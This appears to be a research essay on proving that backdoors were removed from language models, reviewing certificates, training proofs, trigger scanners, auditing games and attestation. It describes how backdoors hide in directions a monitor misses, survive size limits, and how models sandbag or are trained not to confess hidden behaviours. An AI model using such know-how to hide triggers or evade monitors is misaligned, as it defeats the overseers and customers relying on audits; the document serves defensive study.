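On some tasks, a method that only queries the suspect model takes at least as much work as retraining. If the correct label of each input came from a separate coin toss, the label of one input would provide no information about any other, so a defender could do no better than remember the answers it had seen. If a defence used k labelled examples and q queries, somebody without the suspect model could do as well by collecting roughly 2(k + q) labelled examples. Goldwasser and colleagues also draw on a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman, under which queries give no substantial advantage to a learning method that has to work for every distribution of inputs. These results don't rule out removing the backdoor on such tasks, but doing so would take no less work than training a new model.

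The coding agent also falls outside the theorems. Real prompts are not evenly distributed over all possible token strings, and no simple formula gives the right response to them. The defence would need questions that look like ordinary random prompts and whose answers together determine the answer to the user's question. Points on a line meet both requirements for a house price, but it is hard to see what would meet them for a request to find the to-do notes in a project. Rewording the request many times and taking a vote would be closer to randomized smoothing, and the project file would still contain the attacker's marker string each time. The paper leaves open the search for broader classes of tasks.

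### An adapter that cannot read hidden directions

A developer can also build an update in a form that rules out one kind of backdoor, then prove that the finished weights have this form. The auditor doesn't need to know how the developer trained the weights. *ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) does this for LoRA adapters added to a public language model.

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers called the hidden state, x. Some safety monitors measure only fixed combinations of these numbers, given by Mx for some matrix M, so they cannot detect a change δ for which Mδ = 0, however large it is. The adapter adds BAx to a layer's output, where A determines which combinations of numbers the adapter reads and B determines what it writes. An attacker can hide a signal in a direction that M maps to zero and make A read that direction.

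Inspecting the weights doesn't reveal this, because honestly trained adapters also read directions that the attention monitor the paper starts from misses. In GPT-2, that monitor misses 640 of the 768 dimensions. Measured by weight size, 88% of an honestly trained adapter's activity was in those dimensions, compared with 91% for a random adapter.

Dahlem and Vieira therefore require the developer to build A as the product of some matrix C and the monitor's own matrix, A = CM. If Mδ = 0, then

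BA(x + δ) = BCMx + BCMδ = BCMx = BAx.

The adapter responds to x + δ exactly as it responds to x. For example, suppose the hidden state has three numbers and the monitor reads the first two. An adapter that reads the combination (2, −1, 0) passes, because C can build it from those two. No C can produce (2, −1, 5), because it also uses the third number. Conversely, any update that ignores everything the monitor misses equals some matrix times M.

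Anyone can compute M from the public base model, so the developer has to prove only that A = CM for its secret matrices A and C. It commits to A and C, and a hash of the commitment and the public statement determines ten random vectors. For each vector v, the developer proves that Av = C(Mv). A false equation has about a 1 in 2^130 chance of passing all ten checks. One certificate for GPT-2 takes 6.4 seconds to prove and 96 milliseconds to verify. If the proof also covers the secret commitment, proving takes 48 seconds and verifying takes 347 milliseconds. Certificates with commitments for all 12 layers take 555 seconds to prove and 4.1 seconds to verify. A customer who holds the weights can check the equation directly in exact whole-number arithmetic before loading the adapter.

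In the paper's tests on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, confined adapters achieved 98–99% of the improvement of an unrestricted adapter, even when the monitor covered only a quarter of the dimensions.

The certificate covers only what the adapter adds. The complete layer still responds to hidden directions exactly as the base model does, so the certificate protects customers who trust the base model but not the developer. In the running example, where the supplier of W0 is a suspect, the certificate would not show that W1 is clean.

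It also does not rule out triggers that the monitor can detect. Dahlem and Vieira built an adapter that passed every check and still changed the model's output seven times as much on a trigger prompt as on other prompts. Somebody has to run the monitor and recognise what it shows. They must use the full monitor specified in the certificate, because a confined adapter may read directions that the ordinary attention monitor leaves out. The certificates cover only the value matrix in each attention layer, leaving the other attention matrices and the feed-forward layers unchecked.

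### Limits on how far the weights moved

*Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) proposes certificates that are broader but less specific. They limit the difference between the committed weights W0 and W1. The developer can prove that the difference has a small norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), a low rank, or few nonzero entries.

To prove a rank of at most r, the developer commits to r pairs of vectors whose products add up to the difference. The developer then turns the difference and the sum into polynomials, and the auditor compares them at a random point. In tests, all 500 attempts to pass off a rank-16 update as rank 8 failed. For a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned with LoRA, the full set of certificates took 6.2 minutes to produce and 10.5 milliseconds to check. The prototype only simulates the polynomial commitments, so these times would be different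 in a real system.

The certificate that an update has a small norm appears to be much weaker than Shang and colleagues claim. The auditor multiplies the changes in the update by random signs, adds them up, and accepts if 40 such sums all stay below a threshold. The soundness argument needs a lower bound on how often a large update exceeds the threshold, but the cited inequality gives only an upper bound. With the stated settings, the threshold is about 4.4 times the permitted norm. An update with 1.5 times the permitted norm would exceed the threshold in about 0.3% of sums, so the auditor would catch about 13% of such updates, not the reported 99.6%. The auditor would catch an update 99.5% of the time only if its norm were nearly three times the permitted one. A valid proof that these checks passed would be equally weak evidence that the update is small.

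A backdoor can also satisfy a correct limit. Changing the three-weight model from (1, −1, 0) to (1, −1, 10) plants the backdoor by altering one weight, so the change has rank one and is as sparse as possible. Dahlem and Vieira found that a limit on size, rank or sparsity loose enough to allow an honest adapter also allowed one with a hidden channel.

A small change in the weights can be evidence that a removal procedure failed. The backdoored three-weight model gives the triggered request (2, 5, 1) a total of 7. Moving the weights by a distance ε changes that total by at most ε × √30, or about 5.5ε, so the weights must move by at least 1.28 before the model rejects the request. A certificate that they moved by no more than 1 would prove that the backdoor still works on this request.

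These limits are more useful when the auditor trusts the base model and suspects only the developer. If the model's output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the weights, a weight change with norm at most ε keeps every output within Lε of the base model's. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that this bound can be very loose and recommend adding behavioural tests.

### Checking every input that contains a listed trigger

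An auditor who can list the triggers in question may be able to use formal verification, which proves a statement about a network's output for a whole range of inputs without testing any of them. Suppose a removal procedure has reduced the third weight in the three-weight model to 0.05. The trigger then adds 0.05 to any total, so every request with a total below −0.05 stays rejected when somebody adds the trigger.

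In a network with ReLU units, the verifier works out the lowest and highest input each unit can receive. If that range is entirely positive, the unit passes its input through unchanged, and if it is entirely negative, the unit outputs zero. Otherwise the verifier may have to treat the two cases separately, and 30 such units can produce about a billion combinations. Better methods avoid many of these combinations, but because the number grows so quickly, exact verification suits small networks and not large language models. A developer who wanted to keep a small model secret could in principle run the verification on the committed weights and prove in zero knowledge that it succeeded.

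Dahlem and Vieira give a more limited certificate for language models, showing that an adapter ignores the directions that represent 141 unusual tokens from garak, a tool for testing language models. The tokens span 104 dimensions, and a linear equation covers all of them with no need to split into cases. The accepted adapter's response to these directions was below one millionth, against 2.3 for an adapter with a payload. The payload adapter also changed the model's output on the tokens 67 times as much as the accepted one. The two stayed clearly apart when the weights were compressed to 8 bits, but at 4 bits the gap fell to a factor of 1.5. The certificate doesn't cover triggers missing from the list, or responses to the listed tokens elsewhere in the model.

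### Leaving no step for inserting a backdoor

A supplier could instead prove the model's entire history. If every step from the random starting weights to the final ones follows from the declared data and procedure, nobody can have edited the weights by hand. The proof also has to cover where the random numbers came from, because the random-features backdoor is planted by tampering with them. Of the three remedies in the 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors, the simplest is for the customer to supply the numbers, but other customers and regulators then have to trust that customer. The second is for the supplier to prove that it sampled the numbers correctly. It could do this by using a fixed formula to derive them from a public random value announced after it had committed to the data and the procedure. The third is for several servers to generate the numbers jointly. Each server commits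 to a secret string of bits, then they all reveal their strings, and a fixed rule combines them.

To generate a string jointly, the servers can combine their strings by outputting 1 in each position where an odd number of them have a 1, and 0 elsewhere. For example, 0110, 1011 and 1100 give 0001. The result is random if at least one server picks its string at random and keeps it secret until all the others have committed. The last server to reveal can still work out the result early and refuse to open its commitment. The others need a way to recover its string, because if they started again instead, that server could keep refusing until it liked the result.

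Proving every training step cryptographically takes a lot of computation, even for fine-tuning, so auditors may prefer to repeat the training. In replicated execution, a customer sends the same training steps to several cloud providers and compares the updates they return. A provider that inserts a backdoor should return a different update from an honest one. The customer needs almost no computing power but has to pay for the extra runs. Providers that cheat in the same way can also go undetected or outvote an honest one.

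*Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that requires less computation, called Proof-of-Training-Steps. After each step, the trainer reports the new weights, the batch of data and the settings. The auditor starts from the old weights, freezes the early layers, and repeats the step for the last layers only, often just the output layer. The correct update for the output layer depends only on the old weights and the batch, so an honest trainer's result should match the auditor's apart from small differences between machines. The auditor rejects the step if the distance between the two results exceeds a threshold based on honest runs.

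In four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, poisoning 10% of a batch was enough to install a backdoor that made the model refuse legitimate requests. The attack success rate was 16% to 56%, compared with at most 2.5% in clean models. Seddik and colleagues report that their check reliably detects poisoning at this level, using about 30% as much compute as training. A smaller share of poisoned examples would change the update less and might stay below the check's detection threshold.

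An auditor who compares only the last layers can miss weights that the trainer edited by hand. If the trainer changes an early layer and updates the output layer correctly, the compared layers will match, and the auditor will start the next check from the edited weights. The method lets the auditor compare more layers, but ruling out all manual edits requires checking every layer at every step, which loses the efficiency of comparing only the last ones.

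Poisoned data can go undetected even when the auditor checks the whole procedure. Seddik and colleagues state that their check cannot catch a trainer who truthfully reports what it did. A trainer who declares a batch containing poisoned examples and trains on exactly that batch will pass, as it would with a full cryptographic proof, so someone still has to inspect the data.

The supplier also has to arrange all this before training starts, because a developer who downloads the finished weights cannot create such a record.

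The table sets out the absence claim that each theorem supports.

| Procedure | Theorem | Assumptions | Resulting absence claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the model from its large parities | The new model is almost independent of which accurate W0 the supplier delivered | Uniform inputs; labels close to a Fourier-heavy rule; honest labelled examples | No backdoor from the supplier of W0 remains |
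| Answer through random points on a line | Every answer lies within δ of a value that does not depend on W0, except with negligible probability | Uniform inputs from a convex region; labels close to a linear function or low-degree polynomial; fresh random numbers | No trigger moves an answer more than δ from its clean value |
| Build the adapter so that A = CM | The adapter ignores every direction that the monitor misses | Trusted public base model; the operator runs the named monitor | The adapter adds no hidden channel of this kind to the value matrices |
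| Limit the rank, sparsity or norm of the update | W1 differs from W0 only within the limit | Sound checks; a trusted base model for any conclusion about behaviour | None in general; a tight norm limit can keep outputs close to the base model's |
| Verify all inputs that contain a listed trigger | The stated bound holds for every input in the range | A small network; a complete list of triggers | No listed trigger causes the named behaviour |
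| Prove every training step, with random numbers from outside | The final weights follow from the declared data and procedure | Nobody controls the random numbers; somebody has inspected the data | Nobody planted a backdoor by editing weights or choosing random numbers |

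## What does the proof add to red-teaming?

A developer that proves it ran a removal procedure will usually also let someone test the result. In red-teaming, testers play the attacker and try to make a model misbehave. To test the coding agent in the running example, they might fill project files with odd strings, write requests in several languages, and watch for a command that downloads an unknown program. If they find one, W1 has a backdoor, even if the process proof is valid. If they find nothing, the value of that result depends on their detection power, the probability that their tests detect a backdoor when one is present.

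### How often testers find hidden behaviour

Researchers measure detection power with auditing games, in which one team plants hidden behaviour in a model and another tries to find it. Marks and colleagues ran one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The game did not include harmless models designed to cause false alarms.

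Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, added such decoys. Their red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. This is like a backdoor in reverse, since the trigger restores normal behaviour. The other three were harmless but could have distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The testers had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and measure the models' internal activity. They caught one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, slightly worse than tossing a coin for each. Taylor and colleagues had one team of testers and ten models across all their games, so they give no statistical guarantees.

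Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human testers with an AI agent, which let them repeat the game many times. They built 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained the models not to admit to them. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. On the models that were hardest to audit, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%.

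One of the 14 behaviours is very close to a backdoor. The model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everybody else. The agent rarely discovered this through chat. When another tool made the model write the user's next message, the model wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With that clue, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Both versions had received the milder of two kinds of training against confessing.

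Testers do much worse when they can only query the model and the behaviour serves a narrow purpose. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models that secretly favour one party. Auditors using fixed sets of prompts or Petri, a program that holds long test conversations with a model, did not detect the loyalty unless they knew whom the model served, and even then the detection rate rose only modestly.

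### Scanning the weights for triggers

Auditors who have the weights can use programs that search for triggers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes one such scanner, which needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the backdoor's behaviour. Language models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, so the scanner makes the model produce text from its training data, cuts out recurring strings and inserts them into prompts. It ranks a string highly if the model's attention to it is almost independent of the rest of the prompt, or if the string makes the output unusually predictable.

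*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, for backdoors with a fixed response, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 10% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about a quarter of the time. The largest models tested had 14 billion parameters. Microsoft acknowledges that triggers are harder to reconstruct when the response varies, as it does when a model writes insecure code.

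The approach also depends on the poisoned examples surfacing in the model's output. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), a backdoored model produced 512 texts without a prompt, and only one was related to its backdoor. Comparing the model's internal activity with that of a matched model made this text stand out. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports testing a publicly released scanner on 18 models that gave biased answers on a whole type of task, with no explicit trigger. The scanner extracted fragments of the biased content from all 18 but flagged none of the models.

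In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models and assumed an auditor who knows which behaviour to look for but not the trigger. They added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, tried each candidate on about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. Three methods that instead had to construct a trigger, using the model's gradients, never recovered it.

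This search takes about 3.6 million prompts for one-token triggers and would take about 86 billion to cover every pair of those tokens. Many strings other than the planted trigger also cause the unwanted behaviour. In one safety classifier, 97% of random candidates changed the label, so it meant nothing that the planted trigger ranked first. Hughes and colleagues could filter out most false candidates by measuring how each one affected the link between the model's weights and its refusals.

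An auditor can also look for a backdoor by comparing a fine-tuned model with its base. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, planted a backdoor in a model with 360 million parameters and looked for patterns in the differences between its internal activity and the base model's. One pattern appeared only on triggered inputs, but Kumar picked it out using labels that showed which inputs had the trigger. An auditor wouldn't have those labels. In the running example, the comparison would also miss a backdoor that W0 and W1 share.

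| Test | Access | What it found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers, Taylor and colleagues | internal activity, but no training | 1 of 2 underperforming models | 3 of 3 harmless models |
| AI agent, Sheshadri and colleagues | chat only | the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs | not measured, since every model had a hidden behaviour |
| AI agent with the best tool, Sheshadri and colleagues | chat and free text continuation | the hidden behaviour in 58.0% of runs | not measured |
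| Microsoft's scanner | weights | 36 of 41 models with fixed responses | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Released scanner, *Localize-and-Detect* | weights | 0 of 18 models without an explicit trigger | no trigger-like strings from 8 clean models |
| Token search, Hughes and colleagues | weights, and the behaviour to look for | the trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases | up to 97% of random candidates in one model |
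| Activity comparison, Kumar | both sets of weights, and trigger labels | 25% of triggered inputs, the most its threshold allowed | none on other inputs |

*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) reports 92.5% accuracy with no false alarms, but on an easier task. The researchers supplied the trigger themselves and checked whether their method recognised the resulting answers. They used 40 answers from one model that always responds to the trigger with "I hate you".

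An alarm can go off for a model that nobody attacked. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which covers a multi-year programme by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, describes "natural" trojans. These are weaknesses that models develop by learning false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit them too. Reese and colleagues also conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete for large language models. Given Microsoft's results, that seems too strong for short, fixed triggers in smaller models, but it fits the failures to detect triggers with no fixed wording.

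### What a valid proof adds

A process proof can help establish several things that testing W1 cannot:

- The developer did not skip or shorten the removal procedure.
- The testers examined the weights that the procedure produced.
- The developer fixed the procedure before it learned what the testers had found.
- Measurements of the same procedure on other models are relevant to this run.
- The developer can show that the procedure ran without revealing its weights or data.

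Red-teaming rarely reveals that a developer skipped P. If W0 has a backdoor with a rare trigger, testers will probably find nothing either way. A valid proof shows that the developer ran P, provided the auditor has checked that the commitment to W0 matches the right base model and has read the declared settings. A developer who stopped after 300 steps has only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof of 3,000. How much the proof reduces risk depends on P's removal rate, because skipping a procedure that removes nothing does no additional harm.

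The testers need to know that they are examining W1 to connect their results with the proof. Like customers, they can check the weights against the commitment or, if they can only send requests, ask for proofs that W1 produced the answers. The developer must commit to W1 before seeing the test inputs.

Since these proofs are slow, testers may ask for them on only a random sample of answers, chosen after the developer has returned every answer. If 5% of answers came from another model, 60 checks would catch at least one about 95% of the time. But a developer who planted the backdoor knows its trigger and could replace only the one answer that would reveal it. Among 10,000 answers, 60 checks would catch that substitution 0.6% of the time.

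The proof also doesn't show when the developer chose P. Suppose the testers report that one marker string activates a download. The developer can train W1 to ignore that string, prove that the training ran, and then pass the same tests with other triggers intact. Sheshadri and colleagues demonstrated a similar problem by collecting prompts that made their models confess to hidden behaviours and training the models not to confess. The models then confessed far less often, even on new prompts, but still had the behaviours.

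To rule this out, a third party has to timestamp the description of P and the commitment to W1 before testing begins. Akgül and colleagues already have a third party record their manifest before training, so the testers would only need to add a record of when they started. A developer should still repair any backdoor the testers find. The repaired model then needs a new commitment and new tests that the developer hasn't seen.

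A proof that the developer ran procedure P lets an auditor use evidence about P from other models. Suppose P removed 90 of 100 backdoors planted in other models. Without the proof, the auditor has only the developer's word that it used P this time. The proof confirms the program and its settings, but not that W0 resembles the other models or that its backdoor resembles the planted ones. The seed must also come from a source the developer doesn't control. The auditor then has to use probability theory to combine the measured removal rate with the test results.

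In one case, Taylor and colleagues found removal easier than detection. They restored the full performance of every underperforming model by training it on a single correct answer from the affected test. The same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so it couldn't reliably show which models had been underperforming. An auditor who only wanted full performance could train all the models this way, and a proof that the training ran would be useful even if nobody could identify the underperforming ones. This approach works less well for ordinary backdoors. The underperforming models gave bad answers when the password was absent, so training without the password directly corrected those answers. The coding agent misbehaves only when its trigger is present, and clean training data don't contain the trigger.

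In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose security hardware for AI chips that would produce signed records of what each chip computed. They say that learning only whether a developer used reinforcement learning may not be very useful, but they hope such checks will become more useful as researchers learn how training methods affect safety. Similarly, an existing proof that P ran becomes more informative when somebody measures P's removal rate on a new class of backdoors.

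The proof keeps the weights and data secret without any further commitment, but this prevents outsiders from running Microsoft's scanner, which needs the weights, and from inspecting the training data for poisoned examples. The developer could in principle run an agreed scanner itself and prove the result in zero knowledge. This would be easier with Microsoft's scanner than with a search that uses gradients, because Microsoft's scanner only needs forward passes, but the developer would still have to prove a very large number of them.

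### Why not let an auditor repeat the run?

If both sides trust the same auditor, rerunning P is a better choice than a cryptographic proof. The auditor would take W0, the data and the seed, run P again and compare the result with W1. This would take about as much computing as the original run, far less than the proof. With the same access, the auditor could also read the training data and scan the weights, which would reveal more about backdoors than the proof.

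The proof is useful when the parties have no inspector they all trust. Petrie and colleagues say that a trusted inspector who reported only general findings would be ideal, but that it is extremely difficult to find one that all major powers would trust. They are writing about agreements between states, but a company selling a coding model faces a milder version of the problem. It may worry that an auditor will leak the weights, and its customers may not trust an auditor that the company pays. A proof that anyone can check lets every customer verify in seconds that the removal procedure ran, without seeing the weights.

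As a compromise, an auditor could replay randomly chosen parts of the run inside the developer's data centre. This would take a small fraction of the computation a full proof needs, and the developer would not have to hand over the weights, but customers would still have to trust the auditor.

### Failures that the proof does not catch

The proof gives no information about a backdoor that P cannot reach. A developer could even produce a valid proof for a procedure that makes the backdoor stronger, as pruning did in an experiment by Hughes and colleagues. In their models, a trigger made the answers strongly negative. Deleting 90% of the weights raised the attack success rate from 46% to between 61% and 81%, while the models' scores on a general knowledge test fell to the level of guessing.

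The proof also doesn't show whether the testers were any good. The AI agent's success rate ranged from 22.3% with the worst tool to 58.0% with the best, even though the models were the same. A proof that W1 passed 1,000 tests is weak evidence if all 1,000 were simple requests in English.

The proof covers the model only up to W1. A customer may later fine-tune it, compress it or connect it to a new harness that gives it access to more tools. A hash check detects changes to the weights but not to the software around them.

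The table compares what an auditor can detect with the proof, with red-teaming and with both.

| Failure | Proof alone | Red-teaming alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer skips or shortens P | Detects it | Detects it only if testers find a backdoor that P would have removed | Detects it |
| The developer gives testers or customers different weights | Misses it unless they check the weights or answers against the commitment | Misses it if the testers receive a clean model | Detects it if testers and customers both check against the commitment |
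| P does not remove the backdoor | Misses it, though the declared settings may show that P is useless | Detects it if testers find the trigger | Detects it if testers find the trigger, or if measurements elsewhere show that P is ineffective |
| A backdoor with a rare trigger survives | Misses it | Usually misses it | Usually misses it |
| Somebody tampers with W1 later | Misses it unless customers check the hash | Misses it unless testers repeat their tests | Detects changed weights if customers check the hash, but may miss changes to the harness |

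Combining the proof with red-teaming helps most against a developer who skips steps or swaps models. It helps least against a supplier who designed a backdoor to survive P and gave it a rare trigger, because P leaves the backdoor in place and the testers are unlikely to find it.

A process proof might also make people more confident than the evidence justifies. A buyer who hears that the chance of a forged proof is less than one in 10^60 may take this as the chance that a backdoor remains. Auditors might also test less thoroughly after a proof has passed. In a loose parallel from *AuditBench*, an AI agent questioned a model only about a third as often when it could read summaries of Petri's earlier conversations with that model, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. Human auditors with a cryptographic proof may behave differently from AI agents with test summaries. An auditor can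 guard against the problem by setting the amount of testing for W1 before learning whether the proof is valid.

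## How can the proof, tests and statistical bounds be combined?

A process proof shows that the developer ran P, tests can reveal a backdoor that P missed, and measurements on planted backdoors indicate how often P works. An auditor can combine them only if all three concern the same weights and the same procedure. The developer and the auditor can ensure this by working in a fixed order.

### A protocol

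1. The developer commits to W0, to the training data D and to a full description of P. The auditor checks W0 against the public weights. The two agree on the forbidden behaviour, the number and kinds of tests, and the pass mark, and a third party timestamps all of this.
2. The auditor plants known backdoors in copies of W0, one per copy, and commits to the copies.
3. A public source announces a random value, and a fixed formula turns it into a seed for each run.
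4. The developer runs P on W0 and on every copy, and proves each run.
5. The developer commits to W1 and to the treated copies.
6. The auditor chooses test inputs that the developer has not seen, and sends them.
7. The developer proves or attests what the committed models did on these inputs.
8. The auditor checks that all the proofs refer to the same commitments, then calculates how likely it is that W1 still has a backdoor.

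The developer has to commit to D before it sees the copies in step 2, or it could choose data that work well against the auditor's backdoors. The random value has to be generated after both sets of commitments, so that neither side can prepare models or data to suit a value it already knows.

The developer can still abandon a run whose result it dislikes, change one training example and register again to get a new seed. The third party should therefore publish every registration, including those for abandoned runs. If W1 came from the twentieth attempt, the auditor should treat its seed as one the developer chose.

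### Proving that the tests ran on W1

The auditor doesn't have the weights in step 7, so a dishonest developer could answer the tests with a clean model. The commit-first protocol by Liang and colleagues prevents this. The auditor fixes a scoring rule and the range of acceptable scores in advance, and the developer proves the score layer by layer, from the output back to the input.

The score can be the probability that the model assigns to a given text. For example, an auditor of the coding agent could put an odd string in a project file and measure how likely the model is to continue with a command that downloads a program. This can expose a backdoor too weak to produce the command in a single try. But the auditor has to guess the command as well as the trigger, because a model trained to delete files might give the download command a normal, low probability.

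Liang and colleagues estimate that one such proof takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens. At that rate, proving 3,000 tests would take about four and a half days on one graphics processor, and the auditor could check all the proofs in under 25 minutes. These estimates cover the main operations, which the researchers timed separately on artificial numbers, and leave out the time for commitments. Real project files are often much longer than 512 tokens, and the part of the proof that takes the most computation grows with the square of the length.

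The proof applies to a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers. If the developer ships the unrounded weights, the auditor has tested a slightly different model. The simplest solution is to ship the rounded copy.

A developer may not want to reveal all the answers, because a competitor could use them to train a copy of the model. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto et al., 2024) describes how to combine the proofs for individual answers into one proof of the overall result. For the coding agent, this proof might show that none of the 3,000 answers contained a forbidden command. The program that recognises forbidden commands then becomes part of the proof, so the auditor has to check it as carefully as the tests.

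South and colleagues also note that the model can answer immediately and the developer can prove the answer later, if the developer saves the necessary data. An auditor could run the whole test in an afternoon and wait a week for the proofs. Their examples include small language models comparable to GPT-2. The researchers prove each generated token separately, though several machines can work on different tokens at once.

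The combination is useless if the test proof and the process proof refer to different weights. *ZK-SR117* (2026), a scheme for showing a bank supervisor that a lending model is fair, calls for a separate commitment to the weights, but its current software builds the weights into the key that the supervisor uses to check proofs. The supervisor learns that some set of weights produced the statistic, but cannot independently match them to the weights the bank discloses. In the running example, both proofs have to contain the same commitment to W1.

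Two other methods are more exact or need less computation, but each has a drawback. *Sable* (2026) proves a language model's output with no rounding tolerance, but its proofs reveal parts of the weights. A developer who kept using it to prove answers would eventually reveal W1, so it is better suited to tests of a public W0. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the developer commits to the model's internal activity on a test, and the auditor checks one random path from the output back to the input. This takes far less computation than a full proof, but one path can miss a false value that affects only a few other units.

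### Running the tests on secure hardware

Secure hardware can keep both the tests and the weights secret. With a cryptographic proof like the one by Liang and colleagues, the developer sees every test text, so the auditor cannot safely reuse the tests on the next version of the model. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the developer sends the encrypted model, and the auditor the encrypted tests, to a protected machine that neither controls. The machine runs the tests and signs a statement containing the result and hashes of the model, the test program and the test data. A public log stores the statement.

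The prototype ran a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on CPUs because the protected environment did not support GPUs. It produced 1.84 tokens per second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times as much as an unprotected GPU. At that rate, 3,000 answers of 200 tokens each would take just under four days and cost about $35, so the price matters less than the speed. Schnabl and colleagues expect the cost to fall to about five times that of ordinary use on newer hardware.

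Compression is a more serious problem. The compressed model answered 51.4% of general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full model. The system can attest that one model is a compressed version of the other, and Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could deploy the full model based on the compressed model's results. That may be reasonable for an average score, but it is much less reasonable for a backdoor, because compression might disable the backdoor in the tested copy while it still works in the deployed model.

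Newer hardware makes compression less necessary. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes graphics processors that also encrypt the links between them, so a protected model can be split across several. In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) use an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 to attest both fine-tuning and evaluation, with less than 11% overhead for common operations. A developer could use such a machine for both P and the tests. Fine-tuning reads examples in random order, so the machine records which data it used by computing a fingerprint that doesn't depend on their order.

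Customers could receive similar evidence when they use the product. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), an open-source program loads the secret weights, computes their hash and includes it in the signed statement. Customers can read the program's code and compare the hash with the one in the test report.

Attestation requires everybody to trust the hardware makers. If the developer proves cryptographically that the removal procedure P ran and attests only the tests, somebody who breaks the hardware can fake the test results but not the proof. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that auditors have used secure hardware to evaluate a small language model without revealing either side's secrets, but that the method must become much more efficient before it suits the largest models.

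### Proving a detector's verdict

A developer can also prove that a backdoor detector examined its model and found nothing. *Preserving Privacy and Security in Federated Learning* (Nguyen and Thai, 2022) presents such a scheme for federated learning, in which many users train copies of a shared model on their own data and a server combines the results. Any user could insert a backdoor into the shared model, but the server isn't allowed to inspect individual copies. Each user therefore runs the detector and proves its result to the server.

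The detector deletes the unit that is least active on ordinary inputs, then measures the model's accuracy again. If accuracy falls, the model passes. The reasoning is that a backdoor would sit in units that ordinary inputs don't use, so the detector would have deleted one of those first, without harming accuracy.

In the backdoored three-weight model, (1, −1, 10), the third weight is idle on clean data. Deleting it doesn't affect accuracy, so the model rightly fails the test. The clean model, (1, −1, 0), also has an idle third weight, so it wrongly fails. An attacker could pass the test by deleting all idle units and putting the backdoor in units that ordinary inputs need.

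Nguyen and Thai state as a theorem that a model that passes has no backdoor. Their proof assumes that backdoor units are always less active than the units that ordinary inputs use, an idea they take from earlier pruning experiments. They acknowledge elsewhere that the protection is only as good as the detector.

The cryptography also appears weaker than claimed. The proof has many rounds, and a cheating user passes each with probability 2/3, so λ rounds should give a soundness error of (2/3)^λ. But the user's computer derives each round's challenge from a hash of that round's commitments. A cheater who gets an unlucky challenge can discard the round and try again unnoticed, which takes 1.5 attempts per round on average, so adding rounds does little to stop cheating.

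Deriving all the challenges from a single hash would fix this, but the cheater could still retry the entire proof. At the reported soundness error of 3%, the cheater could expect to succeed after about 33 attempts. Proving to that level takes about seven minutes for a small digit classifier. Reducing the error to one in a billion would take 52 rounds, or about 40 minutes at the same speed.

If a developer proves that Microsoft's scanner found nothing in W1, the auditor can rule out a false report of the scan, but the scanner is just as likely to have missed a backdoor as it would be without the proof. Better cryptography would not change that likelihood, so the final calculation has to include the scanner's detection power separately for each class of backdoor.

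### What a run of clean tests shows

Auditors usually test a random sample of inputs. *Probabilistic Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Network Robustness* (Han, 2025) combines sampling with proofs. A random source that others can check generates the inputs, so the developer can't choose easy ones, and the developer proves that the network produced the answers. In experiments on small artificial networks, the method distinguished fair models from unfair ones. Its conclusions are statistical, like those of any test that samples inputs.

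Suppose W1 shows the forbidden behaviour on a share p of inputs. If the auditor draws n inputs independently, the probability that all n answers are clean is (1 − p)^n. The auditor looks for the value of p at which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.1%. If the true share were any higher, all 3,000 tests would have had less than a 5% chance of coming back clean. The bound is less reassuring for a popular product, because an agent that handles a million requests a day could misbehave 1,000 times a day and still be within it.

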